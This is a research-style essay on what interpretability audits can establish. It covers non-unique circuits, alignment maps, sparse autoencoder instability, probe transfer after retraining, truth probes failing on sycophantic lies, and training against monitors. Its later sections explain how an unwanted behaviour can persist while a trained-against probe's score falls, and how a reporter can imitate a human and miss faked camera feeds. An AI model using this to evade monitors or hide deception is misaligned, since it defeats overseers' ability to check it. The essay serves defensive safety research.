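Labels from easy cases seem insufficient to settle how a concept applies to strange ones. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, every organ would look normal, but the dog could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. Applying "healthy" and "the diamond is there" correctly to such cases seems to require knowing why people care about dogs and diamonds. The easy labels did not contain that information, so by this argument no method could have obtained it.

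The argument does not prove impossibility, because the process might keep adding cases without ever covering them all. If the first round added the equivalent of 100 cases and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 200. The assumption that a useful predictor is always available also becomes much stronger when the questions include cases where the concept is unclear, which makes its strange results less surprising.

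Narrow elicitation, as Christiano and colleagues define it, excludes cases like the mirror-image dog. A reporter could answer "no" or "unclear" about the dog and still be useful, since a planner that looks for a confident "yes" can choose a different plan. In many other cases, the diamond is plainly gone but people cannot see that it is. Opponents of the argument think a method could generalize to those cases and no further. Defenders reply that setting this limit also requires knowing what people care about, because the labels don't distinguish a harmless change, such as rotating the dog, from a fatal one, such as reflecting it.

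The defenders are right that labels alone cannot provide the guarantee. Every positive result so far has also relied on an assumption about the model or the world: that training had already separated the variables, that images of the same digit resemble each other, or that the labelled states span the new ones. To extend safely beyond its labels, a reporter would need an assumption of this kind that also holds in cases people cannot check.

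## What can an audit of a model's internals establish when explanations are not unique?

An interpretability audit uses evidence from a model's internals to support a claim about what the model represents or computes. The vault's owner might order one before trusting the predictor. Auditors could report that a layer contains information about a theft, that a certain direction represents "the diamond is there", or that the model has no concept of fooling a camera. Rival explanations that fit the same evidence are a much bigger problem for some of these claims than for others.

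### Counting the explanations of a small network

A full explanation of a network's computation identifies the algorithm the network follows and where in the network it runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for finding one. Researchers can start with a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that gives the same outputs as the whole network when run alone, and then interpret its units. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for units that behave like the algorithm's variables.

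A toy network for XOR shows how starting with a circuit can give two different answers. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and the network computes

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad G = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

It answers "true" if $F + G$ is above 0.5.

| Inputs | $F$ | $G$ | $F + G$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
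| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

Each half gives every answer correctly by itself, so each is a perfect circuit, but they use different algorithms. $F$ checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. $G$ checks for "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$". An auditor who found only $F$ would have found a calculation the network performs, but would be wrong to say that the network's answers depend on it.

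A single circuit can also have several interpretations. The unit that computes $a+b$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It means "at least one" if we count 1 and 2 as true, and "both" if we count only 2 as true. In $F$, only "at least one" works, because the other unit already means "both", and two units with that meaning could not distinguish $(0,0)$ from $(1,0)$. In a larger circuit, other units often make that distinction, and then both interpretations fit.

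Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. This is an undercount, because the researchers did not consider variables spread over several units.

When researchers start with an algorithm instead, they usually test it with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the values from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Suppose an auditor thinks the toy network computes "at least one" and "both", and answers "true" when the first holds and the second doesn't. On the input $(1,1)$, the auditor replaces the unit for "both" with its value from $(0,0)$. The algorithm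 gives "true", and so does the network, since $F$ becomes 2. On the input $(1,0)$, the auditor replaces the unit for "at least one" with its value from $(0,0)$. The algorithm gives "false", but the network still gives "true" because $G$ is unaffected. Interchange interventions can therefore reveal a second mechanism that a test of the circuit alone would miss.

This stricter test also allowed more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, each at more than one location in the network.

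As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation did not reduce the number to one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units, but the decline stopped at about four functions.

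Toy networks may exaggerate the problem, since they have far more capacity than XOR needs. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, though these layers had only three units each before the output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines pre-trained language models from three families. It tests every subset of the groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. An audit of a confident answer may therefore have fewer alternative circuits to rule out than the toy results suggest.

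### Alignment maps that can fit anything

The theory behind interchange interventions is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Since a network may spread one variable over many units, researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that re-encodes a layer. They assign some of the new variables to the algorithm's variables, swap values there, and convert back:

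$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h))\big).$$

An alignment map is a re-encoding that the auditor chooses, and with enough freedom to choose, the auditor can find any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that use values produced by real inputs, as most studies do. It makes these assumptions:

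- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof uses $\phi$ as a lookup table. Because each input produces different activations, $\phi$ can identify the input from them, look up the values of the algorithm's variables, and write those values into separate units. The spare unit keeps the rest of the information. When an auditor swaps one of the values, $\phi^{-1}$ computes the algorithm's new answer and selects a network state that produces it, so the map is running the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

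In the vault example, "check the diamond and report" and "check the picture and report" always give the same answer in cases without tampering. The theorem therefore implies that an auditor who tested only those cases with unrestricted maps could find both algorithms in the same reporter, whether it was a direct translator or a human simulator.

Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, a model given "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to" should continue with "Ann". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a nonlinear alignment map, the algorithm matched untrained, randomly initialised models of every size in 100% of interchange interventions.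 The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training.

The scores came from test sentences that the maps had not trained on, so an ordinary test set is not enough to expose the problem. A harder test did expose it, as the scores were low when the test sentences contained names that never appeared in the maps' training data.

The complexity of the map is more informative than the score. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and a linear map came close only by the end, with its score rising roughly as the model learned the task. Training seems to have made the variable accessible to simpler maps, which the eight-layer map's score could not show.

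This is some evidence for preferring simple maps, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how simple a map should be. As with probes, linear maps can miss variables that the model stores nonlinearly, while more flexible maps can compute variables that the model itself doesn't compute. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. An auditor who claims that a model implements some algorithm should therefore report which maps they allowed and how the same maps scored on an untrained copy of the model.

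### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not need a candidate algorithm. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, and approximates a layer's activations as

$$h \approx Dz + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. In the popular TopK design, only the $k$ largest entries stay above zero. If each direction, or feature, stood for one concept, auditors might be able to list everything a model represents and look for dangerous items.

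Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each feature has an encoder direction, used to detect it, and a decoder direction, used to reconstruct the activation. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and SAEs with 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

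The language model was the same in every run, so the differences between the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from the tool. Many features with no match in another SAE were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its nearest counterpart in another SAE detected something unrelated. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature as a unit. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

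### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Seed dependence would matter less if different SAEs described the same information in different coordinates. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that they often do. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the model, layer and dictionary size differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

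Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they occupied almost the same subspace in every run. The main directions of that subspace in one run described another run's unstable features nearly as well as that other run's own main directions did. This is another case of the rotation problem, in which one SAE might represent a plane with the directions for $d$ and $c$, and another with a rotated pair.

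Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) almost always recovered the other 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane is therefore enough to make features unstable across SAEs, though this does not prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

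An auditor can sometimes make a reproducible claim about a subspace even when no such claim is possible about the features within it. For example, if two sparse autoencoders disagree about which directions in a plane are the concepts, interventions on the whole plane can still have the same effect under both descriptions.

Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for how rarely they fire. Unstable features fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments and punctuation. These results are reassuring for general descriptions of a model, but much less so for a safety audit, because a feature for faked camera feeds might also fire very rarely and so barely affect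 these averages.

More training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In an older SAE design, which penalises the total size of the entries in $z$, less than 1% of features were unstable, but the design explained only 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK design.

Stability is still a useful check because it can reveal a failure that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a randomly initialised GPT-2, automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

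### Making the features identifiable

Even if every SAE learned the same dictionary, they could disagree about which features are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen however well the SAEs reconstruct the activations. A dictionary with three directions in a plane shows why:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

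The activation $(1,1)$ equals both $d_1 + d_2$ and $\sqrt2\,d_3$. One SAE could therefore represent it with two active concepts and another with a single different concept, and both would reconstruct it exactly.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello rule out such cases by requiring that features which occur in the data be nearly at right angles. Take any two inputs and consider all the features active in either. For some $\delta$ below 1, every combination $z$ of those features must satisfy

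$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

In the example, the two codes differ by $(1, 1, -\sqrt2)$. The squared length of this difference is 4, but $D$ maps it to zero, so the left-hand inequality fails. When the condition does cover two codes $z$ and $z'$ for the same activation, and both reconstruct it to within a distance $r$, then $D(z - z')$ has a length of at most $2r$, and so

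$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \le \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

The paper's main theorem extends this to SAEs that learn their dictionaries separately, provided that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. As the reconstruction error shrinks, the SAEs' dictionaries and codes come to match, except possibly in order and sign.

They then changed the TopK design in three steps. The first, AbsTopK, which Zhu and co-workers had proposed, allows negative entries in $z$, so that one feature can represent both a concept and its opposite. The second, the identifiable SAE (iSAE), adds a penalty when features that might occur together are far from perpendicular. The third, iSAE-ME, also has an encoder that refines its output over several iterations. The table shows results on Pythia-160M for SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. Overlap is the number of features active in both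 SAEs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs agree on about 23 of their 40 active features, and an overlap of 0.631 means about 31. Most of the benefit came from allowing negative entries, and the final version was slightly less consistent than TopK. But on artificial data the final version was almost perfectly consistent, raising the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello think the difference is mostly because the final version is hard to optimise on real activations. For now, redesigned SAEs are a moderate improvement for language models, and an auditor who uses this kind of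 SAE should still train several.

Consistency between runs is also only statistical identifiability. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) ask what it would take to recover the concepts that generated the activations. In their framework, an explanation specifies how often each concept occurs and what activations it produces. Suppose a layer has only two states, $u$ and $v$, each occurring half the time. One explanation has a concept for each state. Another has a concept $a$, which occurs three-quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two-thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, and a concept $b$, which occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces $v$. Both explanations predict these frequencies exactly. But when the layer is in state $v$, the first explanation assigns it to one concept with certainty, while the second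 gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability.

Their main theorem, which holds when the allowed ways of producing activations are similar enough, splits the question of identifiability into two simpler ones: which changes to the concepts are compatible with our assumptions about how concepts occur, and which are compatible with our assumptions about how concepts produce activations. The only remaining ambiguity comes from changes compatible with both. In linear ICA, for example, the assumption of linear mixing allows any invertible linear map, and the assumptions about the variables reduce these to changes of order, sign and scale. The framework is useful to auditors because they must state both sets of assumptions to apply it, but it doesn't establish whether those assumptions are true of a language model.

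### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Perhaps auditors don't need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have lets them predict and change the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously. They note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Because the predictions agree, engineers can work with either one.

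The comparison is a good defence of rival explanations that predict the same result for anything an auditor might do, but many rivals predict different results. In the toy XOR network, $F$ predicts every output correctly, but an engineer who switched off $F$ to stop the network from computing XOR would fail, because $G$ would still give the right answers. The claim that the network depends on $F$ would not meet the pragmatic standard, but only testing that intervention would show this.

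Whether an explanation based on a subspace intervention is adequate depends on its purpose. Makelov and co-workers found that such an intervention can change a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu and co-workers replied that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the behaviour. Both points can be correct. An engineer who only wants to steer the model may not mind which pathway produces the change, but an auditor who reports that pathway as the way the model normally reaches its answers would be mistaken.

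*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends three tests that help narrow down what an explanation has shown. The necessity test removes a feature and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The sufficiency test activates the feature alone and checks whether the behaviour appears. The specificity test checks whether the effect matches the concept and nothing else. In the XOR network, each half is sufficient and neither is necessary, which describes the network more accurately than "the network uses $F$" or "the network uses $G$".

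For some purposes, auditors don't need to identify a model's algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test only whether two models use the same one. Their method makes altered copies of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether a model's representations are more similar to its altered copy's or to the other model's. If the two models use the same algorithm, the altered copy should be the closer match only about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the altered copy is always the closer match.

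Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers they had built by hand to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of their algorithms sorted the numbers and two checked for duplicates. Congruity averaged 0.43 between models in the sorting group and 0.01 between that group and the duplicate-checking group. They then applied the method to indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.13 across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

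If this holds up, auditors could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same algorithm. But the method still requires a circuit for each model, so some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues measured remains. It also measures similarity between representations only up to a linear map, so two models that run the same algorithm might look different if their representations are related nonlinearly.

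### Which claims hold up

A claim about one successful test is easier to defend than a claim that excludes all alternatives.

| Audit claim | Do rival explanations undermine it? |
|---|---|
| This layer contains this information | No, if a reader recovers it on new inputs |
| This intervention has this effect | No, for the inputs and side effects that auditors tested |
| The model needs this component for this task | No, if removing it stops the behaviour and comparable removals do not |
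| This is the feature the model uses | Yes, since another dictionary may divide the same activations differently |
| The model computes its answer by this algorithm | Yes, unless auditors justify the maps they allowed and test the rivals |
| The model has no such concept | Yes, since another method or code may reveal it |

The claim that information is present in a model is safe partly because it is weak. If every input produces different activations, as Sutter and colleagues assume, then every layer contains everything that the input determines. In the vault example, the planned actions may already determine whether a theft will happen, so a powerful enough reader could work it out from the input alone. An owner who wants to know what the predictor has computed needs a stronger result, such as a simple reader that succeeds on the trained model but fails on both the raw input and an untrained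 copy.

A claim about an intervention is firmer because the auditor has observed its effect. The claim does not depend on what the auditor calls the vector or feature. It can still fail on new inputs, and other interventions may have the same effect, as with the steering vectors discussed earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state their assumptions when their claims go beyond the intervention itself. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, supports a claim about a complete circuit only if the patched components account for every causal pathway and the patch does not activate a dormant one.

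An auditor who writes "This is the feature the model uses" implies that the feature is the only valid one, which the evidence rarely supports. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition". Working with the model's own neurons avoids dependence on the SAE's random seed, but the explanation is still not unique, because researchers have found alternative neuron circuits.

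Claims of absence are the hardest to establish. Suppose a dangerous feature has a 5% chance of appearing in any one SAE. Nine independently trained SAEs would all miss it 63% of the time, since $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$. The concept might also be a combination of several features, or be stored nonlinearly. And a model can follow a rule without storing a statement of it, as a chess program can move its knights correctly without a variable that encodes how knights move. Auditors can reasonably report that they found nothing with particular methods, especially if they used the same methods to find similar concepts planted in a test model, but they cannot infer that the concept is absent.

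When explanations are not unique, it is easier for an audit to find cause for concern than to show that a model is safe. If switching on one direction reliably makes the vault's AI system choose plans that tamper with the camera, the owner has a reason to investigate, even if other directions would have the same effect. To declare the system safe, auditors would have to rule out every other route to tampering.

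Interventions can create internal states that no labelled case contains, an advantage over labels that matters particularly for the diamond. Suppose a reporter reads a state $(D, S)$, and $D = S$ in every labelled case. An auditor who has found the two variables can change one and leave the other alone. If the reporter's answer changes with $D$ but not with $S$, the auditor has learned that the reporter depends on $D$, without needing any labelled cases of tampering.

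The auditor still has to find out which number represents the diamond, since the two have always had the same value. Changing each number separately and checking the predicted footage can provide some evidence. If only the second number affects the footage, it probably represents the picture, and a reporter that depends on it alone is a human simulator. But the first number might not represent the diamond. It could be the predictor's estimate of what the owner believes, which also matches the diamond's presence in every labelled case and need not affect the footage.

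## Does a reader of internal states keep working when the encoding changes?

An auditor who works out which number represents the diamond has done so for one model only. If developers later retrain or replace the predictor, the old reader may fail even when the new predictor makes identical predictions. Suppose the old model stored $(D, S)$ and an honest reporter read the first number. If the new model stores $(S, D)$, the same reporter reads what the camera shows, so the swap has turned it from a direct translator into a human simulator. It still passes its original test, because $D = S$ in every labelled case, but it outputs "yes" when a thief fakes the feed.

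The right reader for the new code exists, since $T \circ h^{-1}$ gives the old answers, but someone has to find it.

### What a re-encoding preserves

Engineers sometimes re-encode language models on purpose. The compression method in *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's internal vectors, which makes them easier to store with four bits per number. *ButterflyQuant* (2025) explains that the output stays the same before any rounding because the method also rotates the weights that multiply these vectors.

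In two dimensions, the rotation turns $(d, c)$ into $\left(\tfrac{d+c}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{d-c}{\sqrt2}\right)$. The state $d = 3$, $c = 0$ becomes $(2.12, 2.12)$, so a reader built for the old encoding, which takes the second number as the camera discrepancy, gives 2.12 instead of 0. The engineers can convert the reader because they know the rotation, but after ordinary training nobody has a record of the transformation.

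| | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's outputs | Same | Same | Same |
| Total information about a fact | Same | Same | Same |
| Accuracy of the best linear reader | Same | Same | Can change |
| Distances between states | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Accuracy of an old probe or list of features | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Restricting the reader can make it depend further on the encoding. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which families of simple readers survive every linear re-encoding, meaning that each reader's counterpart under the new encoding is also in the family. For continuous readers with a fixed number of adjustable coefficients, the only such families consist of all polynomials up to a given degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 case. In their experiment, a quadratic reader kept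 almost exactly the same scores when they converted it to 20 random re-encodings, while a reader limited to 50 chosen terms did far worse than always guessing the average.

### Information that is present but hard to read

Total information is a poor guide to what an auditor can learn. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key or enormous computing power can't use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted readers. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$ is the smallest average loss that any permitted reader can reach:

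$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

The earlier code $(S, R)$, in which $R$ records whether the camera is right, shows the difference. If all four combinations of values are equally common, the diamond's presence $D = SR$ carries one bit of information. The table shows how much of that bit each family of readers can use.

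| Permitted readers | From the code $(D, S)$ | From the code $(S, R)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Quadratic | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any function | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Lee and Kondor hid the same problem in 64 dimensions, where linear probes were right 50% of the time and quadratic probes 100%. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that, with no limit on the reader, any two representations that determine each other are equally useful.

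Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never add to the total amount of information. Decrypting a message creates usable information, as does a network layer that turns pixels into a simple signal for "diamond". *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) summarises a later measure called epiplexity, which similarly separates structure that a learner with limited computing power can find from what looks like noise to that learner.

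A network can't make information arbitrarily hard to read if its later layers need it. If the output depends on a scrambled fact, those layers must unscramble it, or at least extract whatever the output requires. A reader as powerful as those layers could do the same. The encoding can vary less in layers closer to the output. At the last layer, the encodings of two networks that make the same predictions can differ only by a linear transformation, under the conditions given earlier.

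This limit is loose in two ways. A reader as large as half the network may do its own inference instead of reading the model's, as the most flexible alignment maps did. The limit also doesn't cover facts unused by later layers. The vault's predictor must use the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but after that it need not keep the diamond's absence readable.

### Further training and new random seeds

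An encoding can change when developers continue training a model, when they retrain it from a different random seed, or when training rewards codes that a monitor can't read.

Linear probes often keep working after a model is trained further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. Both the safe and unsafe test requests used alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process or a person. Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model: a chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' ranking scores, which were between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base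 models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's output changes only with movement along its weights, so rotation in other directions doesn't affect it.

The alarm threshold carried over less well. In the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and in the reasoning models they flagged 38% to 68%. On this second set of requests, the ranking scores in the base models were only 0.67 to 0.84, while a classifier that saw just the text scored 0.64. The probes were partly detecting whether a request sounds harmful, so a probe can keep working after the encoding changes and still be reading the wrong concept.

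Further training can also change how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model tested, even when the statements contained "not". Several base models still answered questions about these statements badly, and post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant) fixed their answers. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a model's training, and the model became better at recognising AI authorship in newspapers and textbooks, but its judgments of chat messages reversed. Probes that read the text itself changed little. An auditor therefore can't infer from a stable probe that the model still uses the information in the same way.

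A new seed changes the code much more. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia-70M and applied it to eight others that had started from different seeds. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted a single rotation $R$ between each pair of models, using unlabelled text, and the reconstructions explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The size of a rotation in $n$ dimensions satisfies

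$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2n - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so in 512 dimensions its distance from no rotation should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The measured average was 31.99, which fits de Varda and colleagues' finding that axes recur only slightly more than chance would predict.

But good reconstruction doesn't show that the features keep their meanings. On a smaller model, McCann's sparse autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In Pythia, the correlation between a feature's activity in two copies averaged only 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation.

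Drift within one training run can also be large when the reader was trained on an early checkpoint. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia run, the distance was 16.8, and the old sparse autoencoder again did worse than predicting the average. A rotation raised its explained variance to 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the early model. Tsatsos's probes had an easier task because they came from fully trained base models and had to recover only one property, not the whole activation. The kind of reader matters too. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type of probe kept a ranking score of about 0.75 from an early checkpoint to the last, while another type's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

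A reader trained on one model can sometimes work on a different model. Lee and Kondor transferred probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model by fitting a linear map on unlabelled text. The score for detecting toxic text fell only from 0.98 to 0.93, but the score for detecting attempts to bypass safety rules fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Developers still need labels to find out which readers work after the transfer.

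### Truth and lying after post-training

This kind of conversion also assumes that the relations between concepts stay the same. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary post-training can change those relations.

One study trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each on one of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind and also worked well on the other four. The probes transferred more selectively to existing tests of deception, such as concealed insider trading.

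Two new sets of lies were much harder to detect. In the first, which covered sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had given an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the matched honest cases, the expert agreed with the model's original answer. In the second set, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expected false statements, so a true statement counted as the lie.

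Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on the sycophancy and inverted sets. For sycophancy this is a plain failure, because the model had given a different answer when nobody pressed it. The inverted result is harder to interpret. A probe that followed literal truth would score 0 on that set, and one that followed the user's expectation would score 1. A score near 0.55 means the probes followed neither consistently.

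Training on all the sets together solved both problems. The joint probe did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on a single set, so one direction does fit every set, though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. But because the inverted set labels true statements as lies, the joint direction tracks honesty in context, which is not what the vault's owner wants to know.

Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer from a modified cosine between their weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations:

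$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so linear re-encoding doesn't change it. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which depends on the encoding. The result is partly expected, because the second probe already separates the test data almost perfectly. Training that probe requires labels from the new domain, so we can't use the measure to predict transfer to a kind of lie that nobody has labelled.

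Some directions in the same activations are more general than others. When the researchers removed the directions that worked for every kind of truth, they could still read each kind from what was left, but a direction found for one kind was close to chance on the others. When they steered a smaller Llama model along both types of direction, most of the specific ones slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general one slightly reduced it, so a direction that is good for monitoring may not be one that the model uses.

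Post-training made sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on every kind of truth except ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers trained and tested each probe on the same model, so using a probe from an earlier version can't explain the drop. An auditor who retrained a truth probe on the chat model using only factual labels would still get a probe that is worse at detecting sycophantic lies than one trained on the base model.

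Even 0.74 is a weak score, and in two Qwen models the change appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

### When training rewards an unreadable code

Training can put pressure on the encoding itself if developers include a monitor in the objective. Let $m(z)$ be the monitor's alarm score and $\lambda$ its weight:

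$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\text{output}) + \lambda\,m(z).$$

If a re-encoding $h$ leaves the outputs unchanged, $L_{\text{task}}$ is unchanged too, and the total loss changes by $\lambda\,[m(h(z)) - m(z)]$. The re-encoding therefore lowers the total loss if it lowers the monitor's alarm score $m$. Giving up the unwanted behaviour can also lower this score, so a low score doesn't show whether the model has changed its behaviour or only its encoding. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a fixed probe's score can improve while the behaviour persists, although newly fitted probes can still detect the property.

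The safest default is to keep the auditor's reader out of the training objective. Developers should also avoid using it to choose between finished models, since that also optimises for the reader's score, though more weakly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues against a rule that internals should never guide training. Even if that is right, a score that training has optimised is no longer independent evidence, so the audit needs a separate reader.

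After each stage of training, auditors should refit the reader, test it on labels the model has not seen in training, and reset the alarm threshold. The new labels should cover cases where rival concepts imply different labels, such as negated statements and answers given under social pressure.

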